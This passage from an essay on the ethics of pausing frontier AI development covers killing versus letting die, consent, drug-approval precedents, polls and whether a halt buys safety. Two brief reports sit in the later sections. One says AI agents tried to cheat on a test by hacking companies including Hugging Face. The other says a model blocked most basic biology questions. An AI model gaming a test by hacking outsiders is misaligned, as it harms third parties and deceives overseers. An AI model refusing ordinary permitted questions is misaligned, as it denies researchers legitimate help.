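In 1967, Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff could not move. The staff do not want him to die, and his death would not help them save the five. Foot thought they still must not make the gas. Developers who hope to cure diseases with AI do not want anybody to die either, but on her view, good intentions and a larger number of lives saved would not justify developing it if doing so would kill other people.

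If an AI killed people, its developers would still seem responsible, even though the AI did the killing. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a school is responsible for what it does, and it would be odd if having bred the tiger himself made him less responsible.

The other excuse is that somebody else would build it anyway. Yudkowsky accepts the factual claim, writing that if any one researcher died or quit, someone else would find a different piece of the puzzle a few months later. But a member of a firing squad could say the same about his own bullet, and he would still be one of the killers. Being replaceable does limit how much good a single researcher can do by leaving, just as it limits how much harm a single supporter of a pause can do by signing a letter.

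Suppose that killing someone is five times as bad as letting someone die. If the people who die during a one-year delay count only as people whom others failed to save, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the delay drops from 0.7 percentage points to 0.14. But if a legal ban is more like the armed man at the laboratory, those deaths deserve more weight too. In the table, an ordinary failure to save someone has a weight of 1.

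| Weight of a death from AI | Weight of a death from delay | Break-even for one year | Break-even for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 points | 7 points |
| 5 | 1 | 0.14 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 2 | 0.28 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 points | 7 points |

The weights are only examples, and many philosophers would refuse to put a number on the difference. Still, anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, and blocking a dangerous activity is less bad than killing, will accept a delay on weaker evidence than someone who just counts deaths. If blocking aid is as bad as killing, the distinction doesn't change the answer.

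A government does not build frontier AI, so if it does nothing and the AI kills everyone, it has allowed the companies to kill, whereas if it imposes a ban, it actively blocks a possible cure. Someone who thinks a government should above all avoid doing harm itself might conclude that it should not impose one.

The arrest of the organ surgeon suggests otherwise, since protecting people from one another is a large part of a government's job. A government that could stop the companies, but holds back because it wants them to beat a foreign rival, is also like the rescuer in Quinn's train case, who leaves the brake alone because she wants the train to keep moving. By contrast, an ordinary citizen who fails to protest is at most allowing harm, and can do very little to prevent it. The Stop AI founder's phrase "allowing the murder" implies that the government and the citizen are equally guilty.

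### When the killing is only a risk

The organ surgeon is certain to kill his victim, and the hospital's fumes are certain to reach the patient next door. But Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% leaves a good chance that nobody dies. People take small risks of killing others all the time, so the wrongness of killing is not enough to show that taking this risk is wrong.

Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on their roads, so a ten-mile trip has roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of ending in a death. If the duty not to kill forbade every risk of killing, nobody could drive to the shops. But if it applied only when death was certain, it would permit a man to fire a revolver at a sleeping neighbour as long as one chamber was empty.

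Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in a 2006 paper that treating risks as acceptable below some fixed level has strange results, because acts that each fall below the limit can together exceed it. Suppose the limit is 5%, and ten companies each build a system with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone. Each company stays within the limit, but the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 9.6%. A single company that releases ten such models in a row takes the same total risk.

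It seems better to treat an act as more objectionable the more likely it is to kill and the more people it would kill. An act with a 10% risk of causing extinction is about 800,000 times as likely to kill somebody as the ten-mile drive is, and extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. That risk might be worth taking for a large enough benefit, but a developer could not dismiss it as the sort of risk everybody takes.

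The law offers some guidance on when risking someone's life counts as murder. In 1946 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the murder conviction of a 17-year-old named Malone. He had put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, held it against his friend's side and pulled the trigger three times. He had not wanted his friend to die. The judges put the chance of a shot at 60% or more, and found malice because he had committed an "uncalled-for act" in callous disregard of the likely harm to others. If he had used a ten-chamber revolver and pulled the trigger once, the risk would have been 10%, but few people would think much better of him if the gun had gone off.

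People who compare AI developers with Malone can show that some developers know about the danger and could hardly claim after a catastrophe that nobody had thought of it. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities, says in a statement published by the campaign group ControlAI that the leaders of AI companies understand that superintelligence could kill every human on Earth. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee whom Newport quotes, wrote that more senior staff at AI developers are generally more worried.

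But Malone had no reason to pull the trigger. A heart surgeon may also take a 10% risk of killing a patient without being reckless, because the patient may die without the operation and has agreed to it. AI developers can point to the lives they hope to save, and some also believe that a careless rival would build the same thing if they stopped. Whether the rest of humanity would have to agree to the risk is a separate question. Setting that aside, the comparison with Malone is fair only if the expected benefits are too small to justify the risk, which the two sides dispute.

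### The precedent of drug approval

Governments already hold back life-saving inventions by force. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA is satisfied that it is safe and effective. Researchers have tried to count both the patients who die waiting for a drug and those who die because a harmful one was approved.

In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, might save 10,000 American lives a year. Critics of the FDA still cite the figure. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. By keeping the drug out, the FDA had also prevented some injuries.

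In the *Cato Journal* in 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that the FDA's delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while its extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. On those figures, the deaths from delay were at least twice the casualties prevented, and perhaps 24 times as many.

A single drug could change that comparison. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a scientist at the agency, told the Senate that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30 to 40% of the people affected had died. That implies roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths in about five years, several times the number that Gieringer thought the FDA's caution prevented in a decade. The agency's leaders disputed Graham's estimate.

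There is also evidence that regulators can sometimes speed up with little harm. Congress gave the FDA money from industry fees to review drugs faster, and Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access gained patients the equivalent of up to 310,000 years of life. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they estimated that patients lost about 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

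So delay can kill on a large scale, and advocates of an AI moratorium cannot dismiss that claim as rhetoric. These deaths count against a decision to delay even though the victims are harder to identify than those of a bad drug. Still, courts do not try FDA reviewers for murder when a useful drug is approved late. People ask whether the reviewers had good reason to wait, given what they knew, and whether they were waiting for evidence or just for paperwork.

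AI differs from drugs in ways that mostly favour delaying it. A dangerous drug harms the people who take it, so the FDA is often protecting patients from a risk they would gladly accept. Someone could object to that and still support a ban on something that endangers people who never used it. Regulators can also learn from a mistake with a drug and withdraw it, which would be impossible if an AI killed everyone. Vioxx may have killed tens of thousands of people, but doctors noticed the pattern and stopped prescribing it.

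The drug-approval precedent favours speed in one respect. A drug company seeking approval knows which trials it has to run, and the FDA has to give it an answer. Proposals for a moratorium on AI until someone can guarantee safety do not yet describe a test that a developer could pass. Waiting for evidence is easier to defend when someone has specified the evidence needed and is collecting it.

### Counting both kinds of death

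A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can reject all these distinctions. In her view, a patient who dies because a cure came late loses as much as one who dies of poison, and anyone who could prevent either death has the same reason to do so. This is the most natural defense of Andreessen's sentence, because it removes the moral difference between killing people and keeping a cure from them.

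Calling the deaths from waiting a form of murder also removes the difference that might protect the developers, because the deaths from refusing to wait would then be murder too. Suppose that waiting a year would lower the extinction risk by one percentage point, which is above the break-even of 0.7 points. Refusing to wait would then cause more expected deaths than waiting. If the year lowered the risk by only half a point, waiting would cause more.

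An opponent of delay might object that the deaths from delay are nearly certain, while those from rushing AI development will probably never happen. But a consequentialist weighs deaths by their probability, so she must still count the unlikely ones.

On a consequentialist count, any decision about AI leads to millions of expected deaths, and the sensible choice is the one with fewer. Calling one of the choices murder doesn't change the count. For that label to make a moral difference, we have to consider factors the consequentialist left out, such as who created the danger and what they intended.

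By that definition, few advocates of delay are murderers. They foresee that some people may die during a halt, but they do not want those people to die, and they support the halt because they expect it to save more. Andreessen seems half aware of the problem, because he writes in the same manifesto that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, which seems inconsistent with accusing them of murder.

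His accusation would be close to fair against a company that lobbied for a ban to keep out competitors whose AI it knew was safe and would cure thousands of patients. If a developer believed that his system had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, went ahead to get rich, and the system did kill everyone, he would deserve something close to Malone's conviction.

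## Consent, and who bears the risk and the wait

In Bostrom's analogy between developing superintelligence and surgery, the heart patient weighs her own odds and signs a consent form. By that analogy, a few companies would be operating on 8.2 billion people at once, including healthy people, people who had refused, and children too young to understand the choice.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver. A canal bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver asks the family in the back whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would say no. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives OpenAI might risk with its next model, then GPT-5. He accepts that the model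 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks Altman has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because far more lives are at stake and nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger.

In a 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that AI companies are racing to put all of humanity on that plane. People can normally refuse to board a plane, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill people who had never used it.

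A small group has taken such a risk at least once before. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but as Häggström notes, the report on the problem still called further work "highly desirable". The project was secret, so they went ahead without asking the public.

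### How much agreement is enough

Häggström asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent" to AI development rather than permission from every individual. Informed consent in medicine includes the right to refuse. If every person on Earth could refuse a large engineering project, a single objector could stop it, and technological progress would halt. But if objectors cannot opt out, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. For collective consent, Häggström has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

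In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström thinks it reasonable to ask for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Majority consent is a more workable standard than the informed consent he says his own earlier paper insisted on, although that paper argued that the medical idea does not fit projects on this scale.

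People would accept different levels of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He accepts that much because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If a launch needed majority support worldwide, the risk would have to fall to about the median person's Faust parameter. A two-thirds rule would require a lower risk. Either rule would create a stopping level like the one in Bostrom's model, except that people would set it by voting.

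Häggström expects the risk of death that an average person would accept to be far below Bostrom's 18.6%. He thinks that someone asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000 would most likely dismiss the question rudely rather than name even 1%. This is only his guess, though it may be plausible.

Voters would also need to know how many such risks they were agreeing to. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

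A vote would also exclude children under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's people. They have the most years to lose if a launch goes wrong, and most of them could easily survive a ten-year wait.

### The people who would have to wait

Delaying frontier AI also affects people without their consent, because those who are dying now, and whom it might save, have not agreed to wait. Suppose an aeroplane is bound for the only hospital that can cure its passengers, all of whom will eventually die without treatment. Some have days left and others decades. The mechanics say that another week of repairs would make the flight safer. Leaving now would endanger passengers who would rather wait, but some who would rather go will die if the flight is delayed, so no departure time has everyone's agreement.

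A rule requiring unanimous consent would therefore forbid both launching and waiting. Häggström's majority standard avoids this problem because a majority vote against launching is also a vote to wait.

An advocate of delay might answer that waiting needs no consent, just as a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to leave someone alone. But a moratorium also stops developers who want to continue, so it needs its own justification, such as protecting everyone else from the risks of AI development.

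Another reply is that people constantly impose risks on others without asking, for example by driving to work. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses this point against anyone who rejects AGI on principle because it might kill people. Decker concludes that risking other people's lives "cannot itself be the end of the argument", and that the dispute is then about the numbers.

Decker is right that a lack of individual consent does not settle the matter. But elected governments, not car makers, set the rules of the road, and voters can change those rules after seeing the deaths that result. Drivers also share both the freedom to drive and the danger it creates. The example of driving therefore supports Häggström's demand for collective consent at least as much as it supports Decker's argument.

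A harder objection to answer is that a majority has no right to make this choice for the dying. Only about one person in ten is 65 or older, and fewer than one in a hundred dies each year. If everybody voted in their own interest, the people with the least time left would be outvoted. A majority may not vote to kill a minority for its own benefit, and a dying person might say that voting to keep a cure from them comes close to that.

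In the United States, the Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some dying patients take certain drugs that the FDA has not approved. The law makes sense because the patient bears the risk himself and has little to lose. But he could not try superintelligence without exposing everyone else to its risks, and his strong claim to gamble with his own life gives him no authority to gamble with theirs.

The people with the most to lose from a ten-year halt are those who would otherwise live just long enough to get the treatments, and many of them are well enough to campaign and vote. Hospice patients have less to lose from the halt.

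### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists think an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists compare people's objections one to one instead of adding them up, so a million headaches never outweigh a death.

Comparing individuals' objections gets difficult when nobody knows who will suffer. Elizabeth Ashford pointed out in a 2003 paper that aeroplanes sometimes crash onto people on the ground. If contractualists compare the objection of someone who dies this way with that of someone who can no longer fly, it seems they would have to ban air travel, because death is much worse than giving up flying.

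In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that contractualists should compare people's prospects before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and the government can make only one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other fully protects 999 in 1,000, but the rest die, and nobody can predict which children those will be.

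Frick thinks a government may choose a vaccine that gives each child a 0.1% risk of death over one that leaves every child with a limp, even though about a thousand children would die. His reason is that the small risk is a better prospect for each child than a certain limp. If doctors could tell from the children's genes which thousand would die, those children could reasonably reject the choice.

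The government in this example does not need a vote, because it can tell every parent that it made the better bet for their child. Likewise, if launching superintelligence were a better bet for every person on Earth than waiting, someone who agreed with Frick could allow the launch without asking them.

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose that launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would reduce this to 2%. An 80-year-old woman has a 40% chance of surviving the wait and would live through seven of the ten years on average, while a 20-year-old man has a 99% chance of surviving it.

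In an example with invented numbers, a woman and a man would each live another 100 years after a successful launch if AI ends ageing. If AI only cures diseases, the woman would have 15 years left after a launch now, or 10 after a launch in ten years. The man would have 70 years left after a launch now, or 60 after the later one.

| Person | What AI achieves | Average years left, launching now | Average years left, waiting | Better choice for this person |
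|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 80 | Ends ageing | 90 | 46 | Launch, by 44 years |
| Man, 20 | Ends ageing | 90 | 107 | Wait, by 17 years |
| Woman, 80 | Cures diseases only | 13.5 | 10.9 | Launch, by 2.6 years |
| Man, 20 | Cures diseases only | 63 | 68 | Wait, by 5 years |

For a contractualist who compares the man's and the woman's objections, the case for speed again depends on whether AI can stop people ageing. If it can, the woman loses far more from waiting than the man loses from a launch, so the contractualist would launch. If AI only cures diseases, the man has the larger objection and the contractualist should wait.

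The comparison also ignores how many people are on each side. In a group of nine such men and one such woman, waiting raises the average from 90 years to about 101 if AI ends ageing. Her objection would still win, even against a billion young men. Many people will see this as a reason not to rely on contractualism alone, and Frick does not treat it as the whole of morality.

Contractualists who disagree with Frick may be even more inclined to launch. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if a policy is sure to harm somebody, that person's objection counts in full, even if nobody knows who it will be. If the policy might harm no one, people's objections count only in proportion to the risk. Some people are almost certain to die during a ten-year wait, whereas the launch in the example has a 90% chance of killing nobody. On her approach, the objection to waiting would count almost in full and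 the objection to launching at about a tenth. It seems odd to treat a danger as less objectionable because it would harm either everyone or no one.

### Priority for the worst off

Bostrom also thinks the best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people are less able to wait for a safer launch. People whose lives are poor or miserable lose less if a launch kills them, and gain more if it brings abundance. If they consider only their own interests, both groups should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable.

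Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Since the people who would gain most from faster development are mostly badly off already, Bostrom concludes that giving them priority would make the best delay shorter than in his main results.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so their younger populations don't give them more reason to prefer waiting. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap is much smaller, but still there, when he compares the average number of years that people of all ages have left.

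Bostrom's argument about the poor assumes that they would get the benefits. There is reason to doubt this, since tuberculosis patients still die because they can't get drugs that already exist. It would also be strange to accept a higher risk of death on behalf of the world's poor without asking them. More than four-fifths of humanity lives outside the high-income countries, so Häggström's worldwide majority would be mostly people whose interests Bostrom is trying to estimate.

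Prioritarians also have to decide whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom considers several ways to judge this:

- By years left, the old are worse off, which favours an earlier launch.
- By years already lived, the young are worse off, which favours a later one.
- By total length of life, people aged about 80 are worst off in rich countries. Younger people can expect decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. This favours an earlier launch, though high infant mortality makes the answer unclear in poor countries.

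Bostrom rejects giving people priority because they have lived fewer years. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it.

That seems right, but both would die at the same age, so the example doesn't help compare someone who dies at 10 with someone who dies at 80. Judging by total length of life allows that comparison, but it favours speed less clearly than he suggests. The 80-year-old counts as worse off only because a child today can expect to live somewhat longer than she will. If the launch fails, the child dies at 10 and is far worse off than anyone who reached 80. A prioritarian who looks at how lives could actually turn out would give that possibility a lot of weight.

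### The full cup

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life can be complete. They think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living much longer adds little.

He accepts that this view would make the best date for superintelligence significantly later. On this view, centuries of extra life would add little to the value of a successful launch, and the young would have the most to lose from a failed one, because it could kill them before they reached 70. The young would also get priority over the old, who have already had their share.

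In the invented example, the 20-year-old needs another 50 years to reach 70. He loses five of those years on average if AI is launched now, and about one if the launch is delayed. The 80-year-old has already had a full life, so on this view she has little objection to waiting, even if AI could end ageing.

Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and dependence. He sees no reason why life would stop being worth having at 70 if AI restored people's youth and kept their friends and family alive.

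He also cites a 1998 study in which Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up in return for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. Survivors who were asked again a year later were willing to give up even less.

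This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, even in poor health. But someone can agree with Bostrom about the value of those years and still object that gaining them by endangering the young is unfair. In medical ethics, the "fair innings" argument holds that people who have not yet had a normal lifespan should get priority. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become longer too, but that does not help a child who faces a 10% chance of dying before anyone has lived that long.

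### What people say they want

Few US adults appear to want faster AI development. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Older people were slightly less worried, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument. In *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, Pointer (2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over said AI was developing too fast. But most older people still gave that answer, and the gap between the parties was more than twice as large, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing.

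A 2026 CBS News poll, reported in the network's *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were concerned that AI may take jobs but optimistic about scientific advances from it, so people who want to slow it down are not necessarily ignoring its benefits.

Someone who says AI is moving "too fast" may be worried about something other than extinction. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own, to AI. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about delay in an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns on the issue and chose the wording, and "proven safe"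 is easy to agree to when the question does not mention people who might die during the wait.

Respondents to these surveys were not asked to choose between a stated risk of extinction and a stated chance of a longer life, which is the choice they would need to make under Häggström's standard. They were also all Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. That is far from a solid majority in favour of superintelligence, though Pew did not ask about superintelligence or survey China.

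Elections have not provided clear consent either. Pointer reported that in the September 2026 poll, 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A voter who wants a slower pace may not know which party would deliver it.

Bostrom warns that what people say they want may differ from what is good for them. They may be wrong about how dangerous AI is or how good life after it could be, and some may care about future generations. An old man might accept a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren. Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, since the grandchildren may want an earlier launch for his sake.

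Häggström warns that if defenders of an early launch say that people who refuse the gamble are confused about their own preferences, they can override almost any refusal. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he objects to a version that offers people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Bostrom does not recommend overriding people's preferences. Pollsters could meet part of his concern by explaining both the risks and the possible benefits before asking the question.

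### A patient who wants AI slowed

Emma Pierson, an AI professor, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. When she was 20, Dario Amodei, then researching early cancer detection, became her mentor. She is now 35, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries. In a June 2026 Atlantic article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she explained why she hopes for delays in creating the superhuman AI that Amodei thinks could cure cancer.

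One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect a cure soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it". An AI can play millions of games of chess against itself, but cancer data come from slow experiments and trials, and nobody can experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers haven't yet made full use of the AI they already have.

Her other reason is that the same systems would affect much more than cancer. She would welcome more powerful AI if curing cancer were all it did, but she thinks people are moving too fast to make sure its other effects are good. She gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. The company feared that people would use the model to develop bioweapons, so it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. That made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker, earlier models.

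Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that fears about AI are largely about losing human agency and purpose, which a cure for cancer would not restore. People with these fears could refuse Bostrom's gamble even if they expected it to lengthen their lives.

Pierson's essay is useful evidence that not everyone who might need a cure wants faster AI development. But because she doubts that the cure is coming soon, she is giving up less than the title suggests. Another woman with the same mutation might believe Amodei's predictions for the next ten years and want AI as soon as possible. Pierson can refuse the risk for herself, but she cannot consent to the wait on that woman's behalf.

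## Whether a delay would make AI safer

Every calculation so far depends on an assumption about how much risk a delay would remove. Suppose it would remove none, so that frontier AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone whether it is developed now or after a ten-year halt. People who died during the halt would lose their chance of a cure, and the survivors would be no safer. Someone who counts only existing people should reject that halt, and so should someone who counts future generations, because a war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity during the wait.

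The case for delay depends on safety improving during the wait, unless catastrophe is so likely that postponing it is worthwhile in itself. If AI will almost certainly kill everyone whenever it arrives, a ten-year halt gives people ten more years to live. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, postponement alone is worthwhile only if the risk is above 97%, or above 33% if AI would add just 20 years to the average life.

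### What people could do with the time

The most obvious use of a delay is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Carlsmith, whether developers can build advanced AI safely depends on how quickly they learn to make more capable systems safe, how well they can judge the danger, and whether they can hold back when they need to. If they don't have time to make each generation of AI safe before building the next, they will eventually fail. He hopes AI systems will do much of the alignment work, since human researchers are few and slow, but even those systems will need time.

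Opponents of restraint can deny that humanity's survival will ever depend on slowing down. Carlsmith writes that if they admit it might, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where it does.

This is a good argument for being able to halt development, a more modest aim than halting it now. Carlsmith calls developing this ability "building the brakes". It does much less harm than a halt, because it does not delay cures unless it is used. But a well-timed halt would need chip registers and inspectors, and these would also make a badly timed halt easier to impose.

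Developers could also use a delay to learn from accidents. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents tried to cheat on a test by hacking companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei cited the attack as a reason to slow down until risk prevention can keep up. If a company trains its next model before understanding why the last one misbehaved, the same fault may return in a system that is harder to stop.

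Institutions also take time to build. Governments need staff who can evaluate frontier systems, and companies need better security and someone with the authority to halt a project. A delay would not automatically produce any of this. If developers spend it preparing larger training runs, or if the rules stop safety researchers from using advanced models, people may wait years for little gain in safety.

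### How much safety a year buys

Nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety work removes. Bostrom's usual figure of 10% of the remaining risk is an assumption.

By the earlier count of existing lives, a ten-year halt has to lower extinction risk by about 7 percentage points to break even. How quickly safety researchers must work to achieve this depends on the initial risk. If it is 10%, they must cut the remaining risk by about 11% a year. If it is 20%, they must cut it by about 4% a year, and if it is 50%, by about 1.5%.

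Barnett doubts that delay would remove much risk, yet his example of a ten-year pause that halves the risk implies that researchers would remove nearly 7% of the remaining risk each year. He may have chosen that rate to be generous. His critic thought five years could be enough to halve the risk, which implies a rate of about 13% a year, only about twice Barnett's.

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said the data were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) takes METR's report as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two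 years away, and concludes that in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months.

If capabilities now improve twice as fast and safety research does not, developers do half as much safety work for each step in capability. A halt would then be worth more than it was a few years ago. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperforms on safety research tasks, which may mean that AI helps safety researchers less than it helps capabilities researchers. But this is one result about one model, and Mowshowitz also thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much in response to METR.

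### Pausing early or late

Bostrom would put most of the delay after developers have a finished AGI to study. Under his assumptions, the first year of safety work at that stage removes about 43% of the remaining risk, compared with 10% for a year of work before then.

Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, argues in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) that a pause should start immediately. She often hears that it should come later, because safety researchers would then have better AI to work with, and because society may tolerate only a few months of pausing, which it should save for when they matter most. She replies that nobody can time a pause precisely, because stopping the industry takes a while, and that systems keep getting more dangerous in the meantime. She also expects a first pause to make later ones easier, since many people now withhold support only because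 they think a pause is impossible.

One of her readers objected that the Covid pandemic gave practice to opponents of lockdowns as well as to the governments imposing them. A first AI pause might have the same effect if it was expensive and revealed no danger.

Another problem with a late pause is theft. Christiano wants developers to slow down, and puts the risk of losing control of AI over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. But he thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there is a good chance somebody would steal the system or the techniques behind it. Mowshowitz adds that the company would then be in a close race with someone even less able to act safely.

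Suppose that a system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. On Bostrom's schedule, pausing for a year after the system is finished would lower this to about 11%, while pausing for a year before it exists would lower it to 18%. Now suppose that a thief could steal the finished system during the late pause and launch it with a 40% chance of killing everyone. If the chance of theft that year is about 23%, the late pause is no safer than the early one, and if it is above 30%, the late pause is more dangerous than not pausing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who agrees with Bostrom about safety research might still want better security before anyone reaches AGI.

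Bostrom gives another reason to keep a late pause short. Systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous even if nobody fully launched them, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or raising the stakes between rival states enough to cause a war.

### A company that spends its own lead

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Much depends on who is pausing.

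A company that is ahead of its rivals can pause for a while and still be ahead when it resumes. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) responds to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander opposing such pauses. Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, the company publicly stops capabilities work and moves its researchers to alignment and products, then resumes training if its rivals don't follow. It can define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much simpler than finding a definition that suits the whole industry.

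Irving concedes that a conditional pause is hard to promise. Managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

How long a developer could pause without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) argues that American laboratories could slow down for about a month without losing their lead to China. A reader replied that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on an index of AI capabilities, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April. That suggests an American lead of about six months. But no single company could pause for that long and stay ahead, because its American competitors are much closer. According to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, the leading company changes regularly, and the first to build a self-improving model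 might gain a lead of only a month or two.

A pause of a few months could still be useful at the right time. If Bostrom's guess about finished systems is correct, the first 3.6 months of work on such a system would remove about 30% of the remaining risk. This kind of pause is also unlikely to become permanent, because the company has a strong reason to resume once its lead is nearly gone. For the same reason, it cannot provide the years that many advocates of delay want.

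### A moratorium in one country

A national moratorium stops domestic competitors from overtaking one another, so it can last longer than a pause by a single company. Foreign developers could still catch up. If they are less careful, a moratorium might make the most advanced AI more dangerous.

People disagree about how quickly Chinese developers would take the lead if American companies paused. Chinese models are only months behind, but Fithian, who co-wrote the proposal for a ten-year halt on training chips, told Nautilus that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI. Chinese developers might therefore reach today's American frontier quite soon and then advance more slowly than American companies would have. On these figures, the risk of frontier development moving to China is small with a six-month moratorium but large with a ten-year one.

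The government might also exempt itself. Another of Grace's readers imagined a real pause with an exception giving the National Security Agency the most advanced models. Military and intelligence agencies would then build frontier AI with fewer outsiders watching. Even a ban on releasing new models can reduce outside scrutiny if companies keep developing them privately, because independent researchers can no longer test them.

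How a ban affects safety also depends on what it covers. Rodriguez writes in *It's still up to us in 2027* that members of Congress have made several proposals to slow frontier AI or ban automated AI research and development. A ban on automated research could slow the most worrying kind of progress, but a broad one would also stop the automated alignment work that Carlsmith considers so important.

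Another danger is that computing power would accumulate during the halt. Suppose the computing available for the largest training run doubles every year, and a government forbids runs larger than today's for five years but lets companies keep buying chips. Without the ban, developers would have built systems with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times today's computing, and could have learned from each. When the ban ends, a developer could go straight to 32 times. Safety researchers would have had five more years to work, but no chance to study the systems in between.

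A government can reduce this danger by raising the limit gradually when the halt ends. Under Fithian and Holliday's plan, fewer training chips would accumulate. Neither measure would give society the same chance to adapt, which is what worries Carlsmith.

### An international ban

If every country with advanced AI took part, a halt could last for decades without moving development elsewhere. The difficulty is catching cheats.

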